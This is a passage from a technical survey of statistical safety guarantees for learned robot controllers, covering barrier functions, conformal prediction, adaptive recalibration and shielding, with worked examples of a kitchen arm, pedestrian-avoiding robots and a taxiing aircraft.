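To combine the extractor's errors with everything else, let U be the event that the cup enters the true forbidden region at some time in the episode, and M the event that at least one query is a miss. Every unsafe episode either contains a miss or does not, so

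P(U) = P(U and M) + P(U and no miss) ≤ P(M) + P(U and no miss).

The episode miss rate δ bounds the first term on the right. The second covers episodes in which the extractor made no mistake and the cup still passed over the laptop. If it is zero, an episode miss rate of 5% implies that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. It is zero under five conditions:

1. The region that the filter enforces contains the true forbidden region.
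2. The robot starts inside the safe set.
3. At every control step some available command satisfies all the constraints, and the filter does not relax any of them.
4. The constraints stay valid between queries and during the delay before each answer arrives.
5. The arm moves as the model of its dynamics predicts.

The first condition can fail even when the answer, such as "laptop, above", is correct. If the point cloud lacks the top of the screen, the closed surface around the points is too small. An engineer can calibrate on the finished region instead of the words, so that a region that is too small counts as a miss, or enlarge every region by a margin and justify that margin separately.

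*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a critical review of barrier-function claims in robotics, is mainly about the third condition. Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which only describes a region that looks safe, from a valid one, for which a suitable command exists at every state under the robot's real limits. Many papers choose a candidate from the geometry and then invoke the safety theorem without checking that the candidate is valid. The theorem then shows only that the robot is safe if some controller keeps it safe.

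Many demonstrations cannot expose this gap because their robots are safe whenever they stand still. If the command sets the arm's velocity directly and nothing else moves, a command of zero keeps h constant, so it satisfies every constraint that holds at that moment. In Kim's simulations with ten circular obstacles, a three-joint arm of this kind never collided in 100 trials, even when a crude check of the next position replaced the barrier condition. A robot with inertia and the same kind of crude check collided in 87% to 93% of trials. With a proper barrier condition, it never collided at cautious gain settings but collided in up to 82% of trials at aggressive ones.

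The kitchen arm belongs to the easy class because its filter commands joint velocities and the scenes were static. This is a reason to think the third condition holds, at least for the arm as modelled. But it also makes the 40 clean trajectories weak evidence of how the filter would work on a heavier or faster robot.

### When the constraint arrives late

The safety theorem assumes that the robot starts inside the safe set. When a query finds a laptop that earlier queries missed, the safe set shrinks at once, and the cup may already be over the keyboard, in violation of the new constraint. The barrier inequality then requires the cup to move out of the unsafe region, so even standing still violates the inequality. If the cup is inside two new unsafe regions and must leave them in opposite directions, there may be no command that satisfies both constraints.

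A robot with inertia can be in trouble before it reaches the region. If p is its distance from the boundary, v its speed towards it and u_max its strongest braking, it can avoid crossing only if

p ≥ v²/(2u_max).

Kim gives this classical condition for motion along a line. A cup moving at 0.25 metres per second and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 6.25 centimetres to stop. If the extractor first reports the laptop when the cup is 5 centimetres away, the cup will overshoot by 1.25 centimetres whatever the filter does. A filter that had the constraint from the start would have slowed the cup earlier.

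### Random disturbances

The fifth condition never holds exactly. Joints slip, the floor vibrates, and someone may nudge the arm. If such disturbances are random, the filter can control only the expected value of h at the next step, and the second term of the inequality becomes a probability that we have to bound.

The standard result is for discrete time. Let x_k be the state after k control steps. Suppose that h never exceeds some number B, and that given everything up to step k, the filter ensures

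E[h(x_{k+1})] ≥ (1 − s)h(x_k),

where s is the fraction by which h may shrink per step. Then the chance of leaving the safe set within K steps satisfies

P(h(x_k) < 0 for some k ≤ K) ≤ 1 − (1 − s)^K · h(x_0)/B.

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, credit the original bounds to Kushner and give a full proof for barrier functions. The version above appears in Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, with a proof of a few lines. Define

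W_k = B/(1 − s)^K − h(x_k)/(1 − s)^k.

This quantity is never negative, because h is at most B, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next, because of the condition on h. This makes it a nonnegative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever exceeds a level λ is at most W_0/λ. If h drops below zero, W_k exceeds B/(1 − s)^K, so setting λ to that value gives the bound. The argument still works if we stop the process at the first miss, so it covers the case where the robot leaves the safe set before any miss.

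K is the number of control steps, not queries. The kitchen filter runs 45 times a second, so a two-minute episode with a query every two seconds has 60 queries but 5,400 control steps. With s = 0.01 and the best possible start, h(x_0) = B, the bound reaches 45% after 60 control steps, or 1.3 seconds, and is practically 100% after two minutes. A bound of 1% for the whole episode would require an s of about two millionths, so the cup could hardly approach the laptop.

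The bound is so loose partly because it uses only the mean of h, a limitation that *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also points out. The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues uses the variance too, through a result called Freedman's inequality. Consider an arm that holds the cup 0.30 metres from the laptop's column of air, with a filter that keeps the expected distance from falling. Let d be the largest amount by which the distance can fall short of its expected value in one step, and σ the standard deviation of the change. With r = h(x_0)/d and v = Kσ²/d², the bound becomes

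P(exit within K steps) ≤ (v/(r + v))^(r + v) · e^r.

For d = 5 millimetres, σ = 1 millimetre and K = 5,400, the newer bound is about 0.05%. If the cup can never be more than 1 metre from the column, the older bound under the same condition is 1 − 0.30/1, or 70%. If the distance followed a random walk with nearly normal steps, the true probability would be around 0.005%. The newer bound would then be about ten times too high, but it is low enough to use.

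All these guarantees hold for a fixed number of steps. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as with normally distributed noise, a robot meant to stay in a bounded region will eventually leave it with probability 1.

### Model error over a whole trajectory

Disturbance bounds require some knowledge of the noise. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, instead calibrate a learned model of the robot's motion on recorded trajectories. For each trajectory, they compute the largest difference, up to a horizon T, between the true rate of change of the state and the model's prediction. These maxima are the nonconformity scores, and their conformal threshold Q bounds the model error throughout a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ_model.

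The filter then enforces a stricter inequality:

∇h(x) · f̂(x,u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖Q,

where f̂ is the learned model and γ a positive constant. If the model error never exceeds Q, it can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖Q, which the extra term offsets. The true h therefore stays above h(x(0))e^(−γt), and the robot is safe until time T. Since the score already covers the whole trajectory, the guarantee needs no union bound over time steps. In the kitchen example, with γ = 2 per second and Q = 0.02 metres per second, the filter would let the cup approach at 0.08 metres per second from 5 centimetres away instead of 0.10, and not at all from 1 centimetre.

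Sometimes no command satisfies the stricter inequality, and the filter must relax it by some amount of slack. Hsu and Tsukamoto handle this with a second calibration. They run the finished controller, record the largest slack on each trajectory and compute another threshold, R, with error probability δ_slack. By the union bound, both thresholds hold on a new trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ_model − δ_slack, and then

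h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt) − R(1 − e^(−γt))/γ.

This does not guarantee safety, because the right side can be negative. With a starting distance of 0.30 metres and R = 0.02 metres per second, the right side drops below zero after 1.7 seconds and levels off at −1 centimetre. The paper therefore adds the condition that the right side stay nonnegative. An engineer could also enlarge the forbidden region by R/γ, here 1 centimetre, before running the second calibration.

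With the extractor included, the chance of an unsafe episode is at most δ + δ_model + δ_slack, provided the other conditions hold. Values of 5%, 1% and 1% give a bound of 7%. The three kinds of failure may depend on one another in any way, but the new episode must be exchangeable with the examples in each calibration set. Exchangeability is hardest to justify for the first threshold, Q, because the controller uses Q and may steer the robot into states that were rare in the recordings used to set it. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that the scores remain exchangeable. The second calibration avoids the problem by using trajectories from the finished controller.

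A simulation of a car following another at a safe distance used a δ_model of 5% over five seconds. All 30 trajectories with the stricter filter stayed safe, while the ordinary barrier filter, using the same learned model, let the car get too close. Thirty trajectories are far too few to test a 5% failure rate precisely, but the comparison shows that model error of this size matters.

### How many misses in a row the robot can tolerate

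The term P(M) counts every miss as an accident, which is usually much too pessimistic, because the cup needs time to reach the laptop and the next answer may restore the constraint before it gets there.

Suppose the filter keeps the cup at least 0.30 metres from the forbidden region whenever the laptop is in the current answer. The cup moves at up to 0.25 metres per second, and the software now queries the extractor once a second instead of every two seconds. After one miss, the cup can travel 0.25 metres before the next answer, which could leave it only 0.05 metres from the region. After two misses in a row, it can travel 0.50 metres, so it can reach the region after 1.2 seconds.

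One miss is therefore harmless if the robot can stop within those last 5 centimetres. Without delay, this takes braking of at least 0.625 metres per second squared, so the arm that brakes at 0.5 would fail. If the answer arrives a tenth of a second after the image, the cup travels half that distance before braking starts, and the required braking doubles. The robot must also back out to 0.30 metres before it resumes its task, and the constraint must stay in force until then, whatever the later answers contain. Otherwise a second isolated miss could use up the distance left after the first.

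Under these assumptions, the relevant event is a run of at least two misses. A one-minute task at one query per second has 60 queries. With a per-query miss rate of 1%, the two-state Markov model gives the following probabilities for this task.

| How the misses depend on one another | At least one miss | At least two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45.3% | 0.6% |
| Runs with mean length 2 | 26.6% | 14.0% |
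| Runs with mean length 5 | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Runs with mean length 10 | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| All 60 or none | 1% | 1% |

If misses come in runs with a mean length of 10, an engineer who assumes independent errors will overestimate the chance that an episode contains a miss by a factor of about seven, and underestimate the chance that it contains a harmful run by a factor of ten. The 1% of queries that are missed do the most damage when they come in many runs that are each just long enough to cause harm, rather than in a few very long ones.

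Even if nothing is known about the dependence, the tolerance still helps a little. Every harmful episode contains at least two misses, and episodes average 0.6 misses, so at most 30% of episodes can be harmful, compared with 60% under the plain union bound.

More frequent queries reduce the distance the cup travels per miss, but they help only against errors that vary between images taken a fraction of a second apart. If a reflection hides the laptop for three seconds, the cup can travel 0.75 metres at any query rate. A wider buffer or a lower speed would help in both cases, though the robot would need more space or more time.

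The filter could also keep a constraint in force for the rest of the episode once any answer has contained it. If the laptop stays where it is and the cup starts at least 0.30 metres away, the motion is then dangerous only if the first two answers both miss the constraint. The chance of that is 0.01% if errors are independent and 0.9% if they come in runs of mean length 10. But false constraints would also accumulate, and in the benchmark of Brunke and colleagues, 40% of the constraints from the better prompts were false. The arm might soon have no room to move, and if someone moved the laptop, the stored region would no longer cover it.

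## A robot beside a person: guarantees for one control step or for the long-run average

Unlike the laptop in the kitchen, a person walking towards a robot is moving, so the filter must act on a forecast of where the person will be a moment later. Here the learned model supplies that forecast instead of identifying dangerous objects, and a miss is a forecast whose error exceeds the filter's margin. The robot can detect such an error almost immediately because it observes where the person went.

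### From forecast error to a one-step guarantee

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, designed a filter for a robot that moves among pedestrians. Let b be the amount by which a command satisfies the barrier inequality:

b = dh/dt + κ(h) − (a small allowance for the time between control steps).

If the robot is safe now and b ≥ 0, it stays safe until the next control step. But b depends on what the person does, so the robot can only compute a forecast, b̂, from human motions sampled from a learned model.

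The filter therefore needs a margin λ for the error. The researchers set it by conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from the chance of a miss to the average of any loss that shrinks as the margin grows. Their loss is the part of the error that the margin fails to cover:

ℓ(λ) = max(0, |b − b̂| − λ).

Given n recorded steps with losses ℓ_1 to ℓ_n, the method takes the smallest λ for which

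(w_1ℓ_1(λ) + … + w_nℓ_n(λ) + ℓ_max) / (w_1 + … + w_n + 1) ≤ c.

Here c is the average loss the user accepts, and ℓ_max is the largest possible loss, which stands in for the unknown loss at the new step. Successive steps of an encounter are not exchangeable, so the weights w_i decay geometrically to favour recent steps. The resulting guarantee is E[ℓ(λ)] ≤ c + β, where β measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. β is hard to compute in practice, but it is probably small if behaviour changes slowly.

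Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. A nonnegative quantity whose average is at most a can exceed a/γ with probability at most γ, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above a. With ε = (c + β)/γ, the forecast error therefore exceeds λ + ε with probability at most γ. If the filter accepts only commands with b̂ ≥ λ + ε, then b ≥ 0 with probability at least 1 − γ, and

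P(h(next state) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − γ.

The extra margin ε grows in proportion to 1/γ, so the distance the robot must keep rises quickly as γ shrinks. In the paper's simulations, h is the squared distance between robot and person minus 1 square metre, and κ(h) = h. Suppose both stand still, c = 0.01, and λ, β and the time allowance are all zero. For γ = 5%, ε is 0.2 and the robot must stay at least 1.10 metres away instead of 1 metre. For γ = 1%, the minimum distance is 1.41 metres.

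This h is also a poor match for the simulated robot, because it depends only on positions, while the commands set steering and acceleration, which change position only through velocity. A command therefore has no immediate effect on dh/dt, and the inequality as written cannot be used to distinguish good commands from bad ones. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) solves the same problem for a drone's altitude limit by including vertical speed in the barrier function.

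### Tests in a corridor and a crowd

Gonzales and colleagues calibrated margins on simulated encounters, then trained a small recurrent neural network to estimate the right margin from the current situation, including the distance to the person and the forecast barrier value. They set c to 0.01 and aimed for 99% safety.

In the corridor test, a robot and a person met head-on, and the person randomly passed on the left or right. Each of the 100 runs lasted 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. For the crowd test, the researchers trained a model of human motion on recordings of real pedestrians and ran five layouts 100 times each. The table gives percentages of runs.

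| Test and filter | Collision | Constraint violated | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no margin | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Corridor, fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Corridor, margin adjusted at each step | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, margin adjusted at each step | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The fixed margin kept the robot safe in the corridor mostly by preventing it from getting through. The adjusted margin was a much better compromise, but the robot still violated its safety constraint in more than half of the crowd runs.

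Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot fell short of 99% and attribute this to the network, whose estimates only approximate the calibrated margins that the theorem covers. (The published algorithm also omits ε.) But the corridor figures alone do not show a shortfall, because the theorem concerns steps and the table counts runs. If the violation in each of the 15 unsafe runs lasted five steps, only 75 of the 8,000 steps (0.94%) were unsafe, so the robot would have been safe in more than 99% of steps even though 15% of runs were unsafe.

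### One hundred steps at 95%

Suppose the one-step guarantee holds with γ = 0.05, and an encounter lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds. The union bound on the chance of leaving the safe set during the encounter is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If failures were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. It would be lower if the failures clustered in a few encounters, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

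For the union bound to give 5% for the whole encounter, γ must be 0.0005. With c = 0.01, ε is then 20, and even a robot standing still would have to keep 4.6 metres from a motionless person. A smaller c would help, but the decaying weights limit how small it can be. If each weight is 0.99 times the next more recent one, the weights add up to less than 99 however many steps the researchers record. The term with ℓ_max alone then contributes more than 1% of ℓ_max, so c must also be more than 1% of ℓ_max.

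### Moving the threshold after every miss

Because the robot soon learns whether a forecast was right, it can also correct its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard method. It keeps a working level α_t and uses the threshold that ordinary conformal prediction would use for that miss rate. After each outcome it updates the level by

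α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where α is the target, η the step size, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and a correct forecast raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore offsets 19 correct forecasts.

The average miss rate over T steps then satisfies

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + η)/(Tη).

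The proof first shows that the level stays between −η and 1 + η. When the level is below 0, the threshold is infinite and a miss is impossible, so the level can only rise. When it is above 1, the answer is empty and every step is a miss, so the level can only fall. The level after T steps equals its starting value plus ηT times the gap between the target and the average miss rate. Since the level is bounded, the gap cannot be large when T is large. The argument does not use probability, and it holds for any sequence of data.

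For 1,000 steps, a step size of 0.01 and a starting level equal to the 5% target, the bound is (0.95 + 0.01)/10 = 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points. It is this loose mainly because it also covers a robot that misses less often than the target. Missing more often is the dangerous case, and it can lower the level only from 0.05 to −0.01. That allows at most 6 misses beyond the intended 50, so the miss rate over the 1,000 steps is at most 5.6%.

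*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) applies this method to barrier conditions for robots with unknown motion noise. The score is the error |b − b̂|, and the controller subtracts the current threshold from the barrier value. The paper uses the one-sided form of the bound, which guarantees that the probability of being safe, averaged over H steps, is at least 1 − α − (α + η)/(Hη). It applies this bound over a planning horizon, where H is small. With the numbers above and H = 10, the guaranteed average probability is only 35%.

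In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, Huriot and Sibai (2024) use conformal decision theory instead of prediction sets. They add an adjustable number to the barrier inequality, and tighten or loosen the inequality after comparing each forecast with what happened. This bounds the long-run average of a loss that measures how much looser the enforced constraint was than the true one.

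Huriot and Sibai tested the controller with a virtual robot among pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos. In one scene, the robot was in collision for 14 video frames without adaptation, none with either of the two strictest targets, and 18 with the loosest. Even with perfect forecasts, the robot was in collision for 13 frames without adaptation, because it did not exactly follow the velocities the filter chose. They state that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance.

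### ACoFi: switching to a safer controller

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), from the same group, extends the idea to robots that judge safety from camera images. Like the filter of Tabbara and colleagues, its Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) switches from the task controller to a cautious one, here a learned safe policy, when a conformal lower limit on a learned safety value falls below a safety margin. Unlike the earlier filter, ACoFi recalibrates the limit while the robot moves. After each action, the next image yields an updated safety value, and the nonconformity score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeded it. Adaptive conformal inference sets a threshold q on this score, and the filter subtracts q from its next estimate. After many recent misses, q becomes infinite, which forces the switch.

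The theorem bounds the long-run fraction of steps at which the calibrated lower limit is too high. Task actions therefore break the safety margin in at most a fraction α of steps, plus a term that vanishes over time. But the margin concerns the learned safety value, which may be wrong about the obstacle, and the method does not certify that the safe policy is actually safe. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft rather than hard.

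In the first test, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer past two obstacles to a goal. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, the car broke the margin on average in 1.2 steps per run with a fixed switching threshold and in none with ACoFi. With random disturbances to the steering, the averages were 4.8 steps with the fixed threshold and 1.7 with ACoFi. The target miss rate was 20%, so the theorem would have allowed roughly 120 such steps per run. The bound therefore explains little of the good result, which must be due more to the learned safety function and the safe policy.

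The second test used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, in which a car drives to goals among fixed and movable obstacles. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned safety value was negative for an average of 287 steps with the task controller alone, 140 with the fixed threshold, and 20 with ACoFi at a 10% target. The car reached 5.9 goals per run with the task controller alone, 1.2 with the fixed threshold, and 0.8 with ACoFi. The counts of unsafe steps come from the same learned function that the filter uses, so they would not include a hazard that the function fails to detect.

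### Fifty misses beside a person

A robot drives for 100 seconds at ten control steps a second, with the 5% target and step size of 0.01 from before. For the first 95 seconds it crosses an empty hall with nobody to forecast, so the error is zero and there are no misses. Over these 950 steps the level climbs from 0.05 to 0.525. Then the robot passes a person for five seconds. The forecast error grows at every step, so it always exceeds a threshold computed from earlier errors. Each miss lowers the level by 0.0095, and after 50 misses it is back at exactly 0.05.

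The average miss rate is exactly the 5% target, but every miss happened beside the person. The quiet stretch made this worse by leaving the filter at its most permissive when the person appeared. A longer quiet stretch could allow a longer run of misses, because from the highest possible level, 1.01, it takes 107 consecutive misses to bring the level below zero.

*conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for time series, notes that long-run calibration does not guarantee coverage in every local window or simultaneous coverage of a whole forecast path. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) therefore also measures the miss rate in the worst window of 100 or 250 steps. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a method can even meet the long-run target without looking at the data. For a 5% target,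 it could return every possible answer on 19 steps and none on the 20th, then repeat.

The example is extreme, but we have reason to expect misses to cluster near hazards. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, studied robots that must keep a leader in view of their cameras. The errors were larger and more variable when the leader was near the edge of the image, where the robot was also about to violate its constraint. Misses elsewhere may not matter. Kushwaha and Biron prove that a model error beyond the margin breaks the barrier condition only if the chosen command leaves too little slack to absorb it. A robot that stays far from its constraints can therefore be safe even with poor coverage, but one that works at the boundary needs coverage at almost every step.

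Suganda and Hu respond by calibrating separately for states near the boundary and states far from it. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, instead change the standard update, which treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike. Their version lowers the level further when a miss coincides with a constraint violation, in proportion to the violation's severity. In a simulated task of driving a car up a hill, with a 10% target, this reduced the share of unsafe steps from 6.0% to 1.5%. The paper's theorems bound the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. A bound on average cost makes severe violations rarer but still allows them to cluster in one episode.

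### What adaptation offers in return

Defenders of adaptive methods can reply that a fixed threshold has a stronger guarantee only while its assumptions hold, and that a robot's own behaviour can break them. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, a margin designed to cover 95% of model errors did so for the controller that collected the data, but coverage fell as low as 3% for controllers trained later on simulated drones. Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeable data, so its bound still holds when the robot's behaviour changes the data.

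The adaptive method also follows gradual change in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices with a 90% coverage target, and measured coverage in moving windows of about two years. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed level strayed far from 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it stayed as close to 90% as it would if each prediction independently had a 90% chance of being right. They chose the four stocks they display because the fixed level failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

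This robustness has a drawback when conditions are stable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that tight control of the long-run average can make coverage at individual moments oscillate, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A method can avoid this oscillation if the permitted gap from the target shrinks no faster than 1/√T. The bound of Gibbs and Candès shrinks faster, like 1/T.

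A one-step guarantee suits a task with few risky decisions. If a delivery robot decides three times per trip whether to cross in front of someone, and each decision has a failure probability of at most 1%, then by the union bound the chance of any failure on a trip is at most 3%. A long-run average suits errors that are tolerable one at a time but a problem when they add up, such as needless stops or passing people closer than they like. It is also more informative for a fleet that works for months than for a single trip. For collisions, a user would need at least a limit on how many misses can occur by any given time. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies how much larger the prediction sets must be to enforce such a limit throughout deployment.

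Every adaptive method here also depends on learning the true outcome soon after each prediction. If outcomes arrive 20 steps late, the robot can miss 20 more times before the first correction. The threshold may then overshoot because the method issues several predictions before it can observe the effect of an update, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains. Planning several steps ahead causes a similar problem. Zhou, Zhang and Luo substitute the errors of older forecasts whose outcomes have arrived, but concede that this gives no definite coverage guarantee. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, uses intervals that can be wider on one side than the other, but still relies on these older errors.

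A robot can check its prediction of a pedestrian's next position a tenth of a second later. But when a constraint extractor omits the laptop, no later camera image shows the mistake, and the cup may pass over the keyboard many times without spilling. Unless a person checks the answers, the update would count each omission as a success and loosen the threshold further.

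## An aircraft on a taxiway: composing perception errors with a Markov model

An aircraft's safety while taxiing depends mostly on its distance from the painted centreline and its heading. An engineer can therefore list every possible situation and compute the chance that a whole run fails, instead of adding up miss rates. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated version of this task in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. A neural network estimates position and heading from camera images, and conformal prediction turns each estimate into a set of possible states. A miss occurs when the set leaves out the true state. A shield, a safety filter for a system with finitely many states and commands, then removes dangerous commands.

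The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five positions across the taxiway and three headings (straight, left and right). At each step the controller commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. In the published model, the aircraft follows the command with probability 90%, and wind or faulty actuators make it take each of the other two actions with probability 5%. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far to one side.

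### What the shield permits

The researchers first compute a shield for an aircraft whose state is always known. For each state s and command a, let σ(s, a) be the chance of failure if the aircraft receives command a now and the best possible commands for the next five steps. The shield permits a if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the risk the user accepts.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline but points left. The published dynamics give σ values of about 7% for turning right, 13% for going straight and 91% for turning left. The shield permits only the right turn when λ = 0.1, but also permits going straight when λ = 0.2.

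When the network returns a set of states, the shield permits only the commands that are acceptable in every state of the set. If the set contains the centreline with all three headings, the shield blocks both turns, since each is disastrous for one of the headings. It still permits going straight with λ = 0.2, but with λ = 0.1 it permits nothing, which the researchers call being stuck.

### A theorem for perfect perception

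For an aircraft that always knows its state, Scarbro and colleagues prove that

P(failure within K steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^K.

The theorem assumes that the shield permits some command in the starting state and that the aircraft can never reach a stuck state. A permitted command has σ ≤ λ, so the next state is a failure with probability at most λ. If it is not a failure, the shield again permits some command there, because stuck states are unreachable, and the same bound applies to the next step. The probability of surviving K steps is therefore at least (1 − λ)^K.

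For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Lowering it to 5% would require a λ of about 0.0017. In the published model, no command is that safe once the aircraft points left, because a gust turns it further left with probability 5% whatever the controller does. The shield would then permit no command in that state, and the theorem's second assumption would fail.

A longer lookahead does not improve the bound, because σ assumes the best possible later commands, while the controller may choose the riskiest permitted command every time. In the paper's example, which has one safe state and one failed state, such a controller fails with probability λ at every step, so the bound is exact.

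Earlier shields compared each command with the safest one available in the same state. They always permitted at least one command, but even the safest command may be very dangerous, so they gave no guarantee for a whole run. A fixed threshold gives such a guarantee, but it can leave the system in stuck states, where no command is permitted. The researchers construct a system in which, even with perfect perception, a permitted command leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

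### Why the theorem does not carry over to camera images

With imperfect perception, the goal is at least a local guarantee that a permitted command satisfies σ ≤ λ in the true state with probability at least 1 − α. This seems to follow directly, because any command the shield permits is acceptable in the true state if the set contains that state.

But the calibration images come from an aircraft without a shield, and the shielded aircraft visits different states. This closed-loop shift may break the coverage of 1 − α. Scarbro and colleagues suggest calibrating, running the shielded aircraft to collect new images, and calibrating again. However, each new calibration changes the shield, which changes the states the aircraft visits. Scarbro and colleagues leave open whether this procedure would establish the local guarantee.

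Even that guarantee would be optimistic, because σ assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards. It would also not be enough to bound the risk over the whole run, because the proof above needs a limit on the risk at each step given everything that has happened so far, whereas conformal coverage is an average over states and histories. The paper leaves the global guarantee open too.

### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

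The researchers instead measure how often the network makes each kind of error and compute how those errors affect the aircraft. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) had done this for a car near a pedestrian. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to TaxiNet, a network that Boeing uses in an experimental taxiing system.

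The starting point is a confusion matrix, a table that counts the network's outputs for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 labelled images. Dividing each row by its total gives these probabilities for the heading:

| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

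These rows replace the camera and the network in the model. At each step, the model draws one output from the row for the true heading and another for the position. The controller turns these outputs into a command, and the dynamics give the next state. The result is a Markov chain, and a program called a probabilistic model checker can compute the chance that it reaches a failed state within a given number of steps. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, which uses only the table.

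Modelling the shielded aircraft requires a larger table, which records how often each true state produces each *set* of states. The shield may permit several commands, so the model becomes a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice of command at each step. Scarbro and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to analyse what happens when the aircraft takes the worst permitted command, a random one, or the one with the lowest risk.

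The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the table, where a zero may mean that an error is impossible or only that it did not occur in the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but could do so for at most four steps within a two-hour time limit. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, also account for variation within a state. For example, a detector may work much better at one end of a distance range than at the other, though the model treats the range as a single state. They replace each probability with an interval wide enough to cover both sampling error and this variation, and prove that the resulting safety estimate is conservative with high probability.

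### Failing or getting stuck

Scarbro and colleagues took 5,500 images with a small wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft in a simulator. They used 825 of the images (15%) for calibration and another 825 for the table. They set the target coverage to 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995 and λ to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and computed how likely a run of up to 30 steps was to fail, get stuck or succeed. If the actual coverage matches the 0.995 target, only about four of the 825 images used for the table are misses, so the table has very little data on the errors that matter most.

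Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it also enlarged the sets, so the aircraft got stuck more often. At a coverage of 0.95, the aircraft rarely got stuck and succeeded more often than with a shield that used the network's single best estimate. At 0.99 and 0.995, it was very likely to get stuck and succeeded less often than with the simpler shield. A stricter λ also made the aircraft get stuck more often.

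*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) later tested the conformal shield in 200 simulated runs of 20 steps at each coverage level. At a coverage of 0.995, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. The low failure rate is misleading because a run that gets stuck early can no longer fail. Of the 29 runs that did not get stuck, 25 failed. At 0.95, no run got stuck, but 75% failed.

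That 75% failure rate is higher than per-query coverage would suggest. In this version of the task, the shield permits only commands that cannot cause a failure from any state in the set, so a failure requires a miss. If each step independently had a 5% chance of a miss, 64% of runs would contain at least one, so the actual miss rate was probably above 5%. One possible reason is that the system builds separate sets for position and heading, and either can miss. Another is that the simulation drew the network's error rates from confidence intervals instead of using the measured values.

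How bad it is to get stuck depends on what the aircraft does next. It could take another picture, stop, or alert a person, but the 2025 model ends the run as soon as the aircraft gets stuck. Stopping delays the aircraft by a few minutes on an empty taxiway, but it could be dangerous on an active runway, where an engineer would have to count those runs as unsafe.

### Errors that last

The model draws a new set of states at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current true state. If low sun on wet concrete causes the network to err at one step, its probability of being right in the model is still the usual one a moment later in the same place. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

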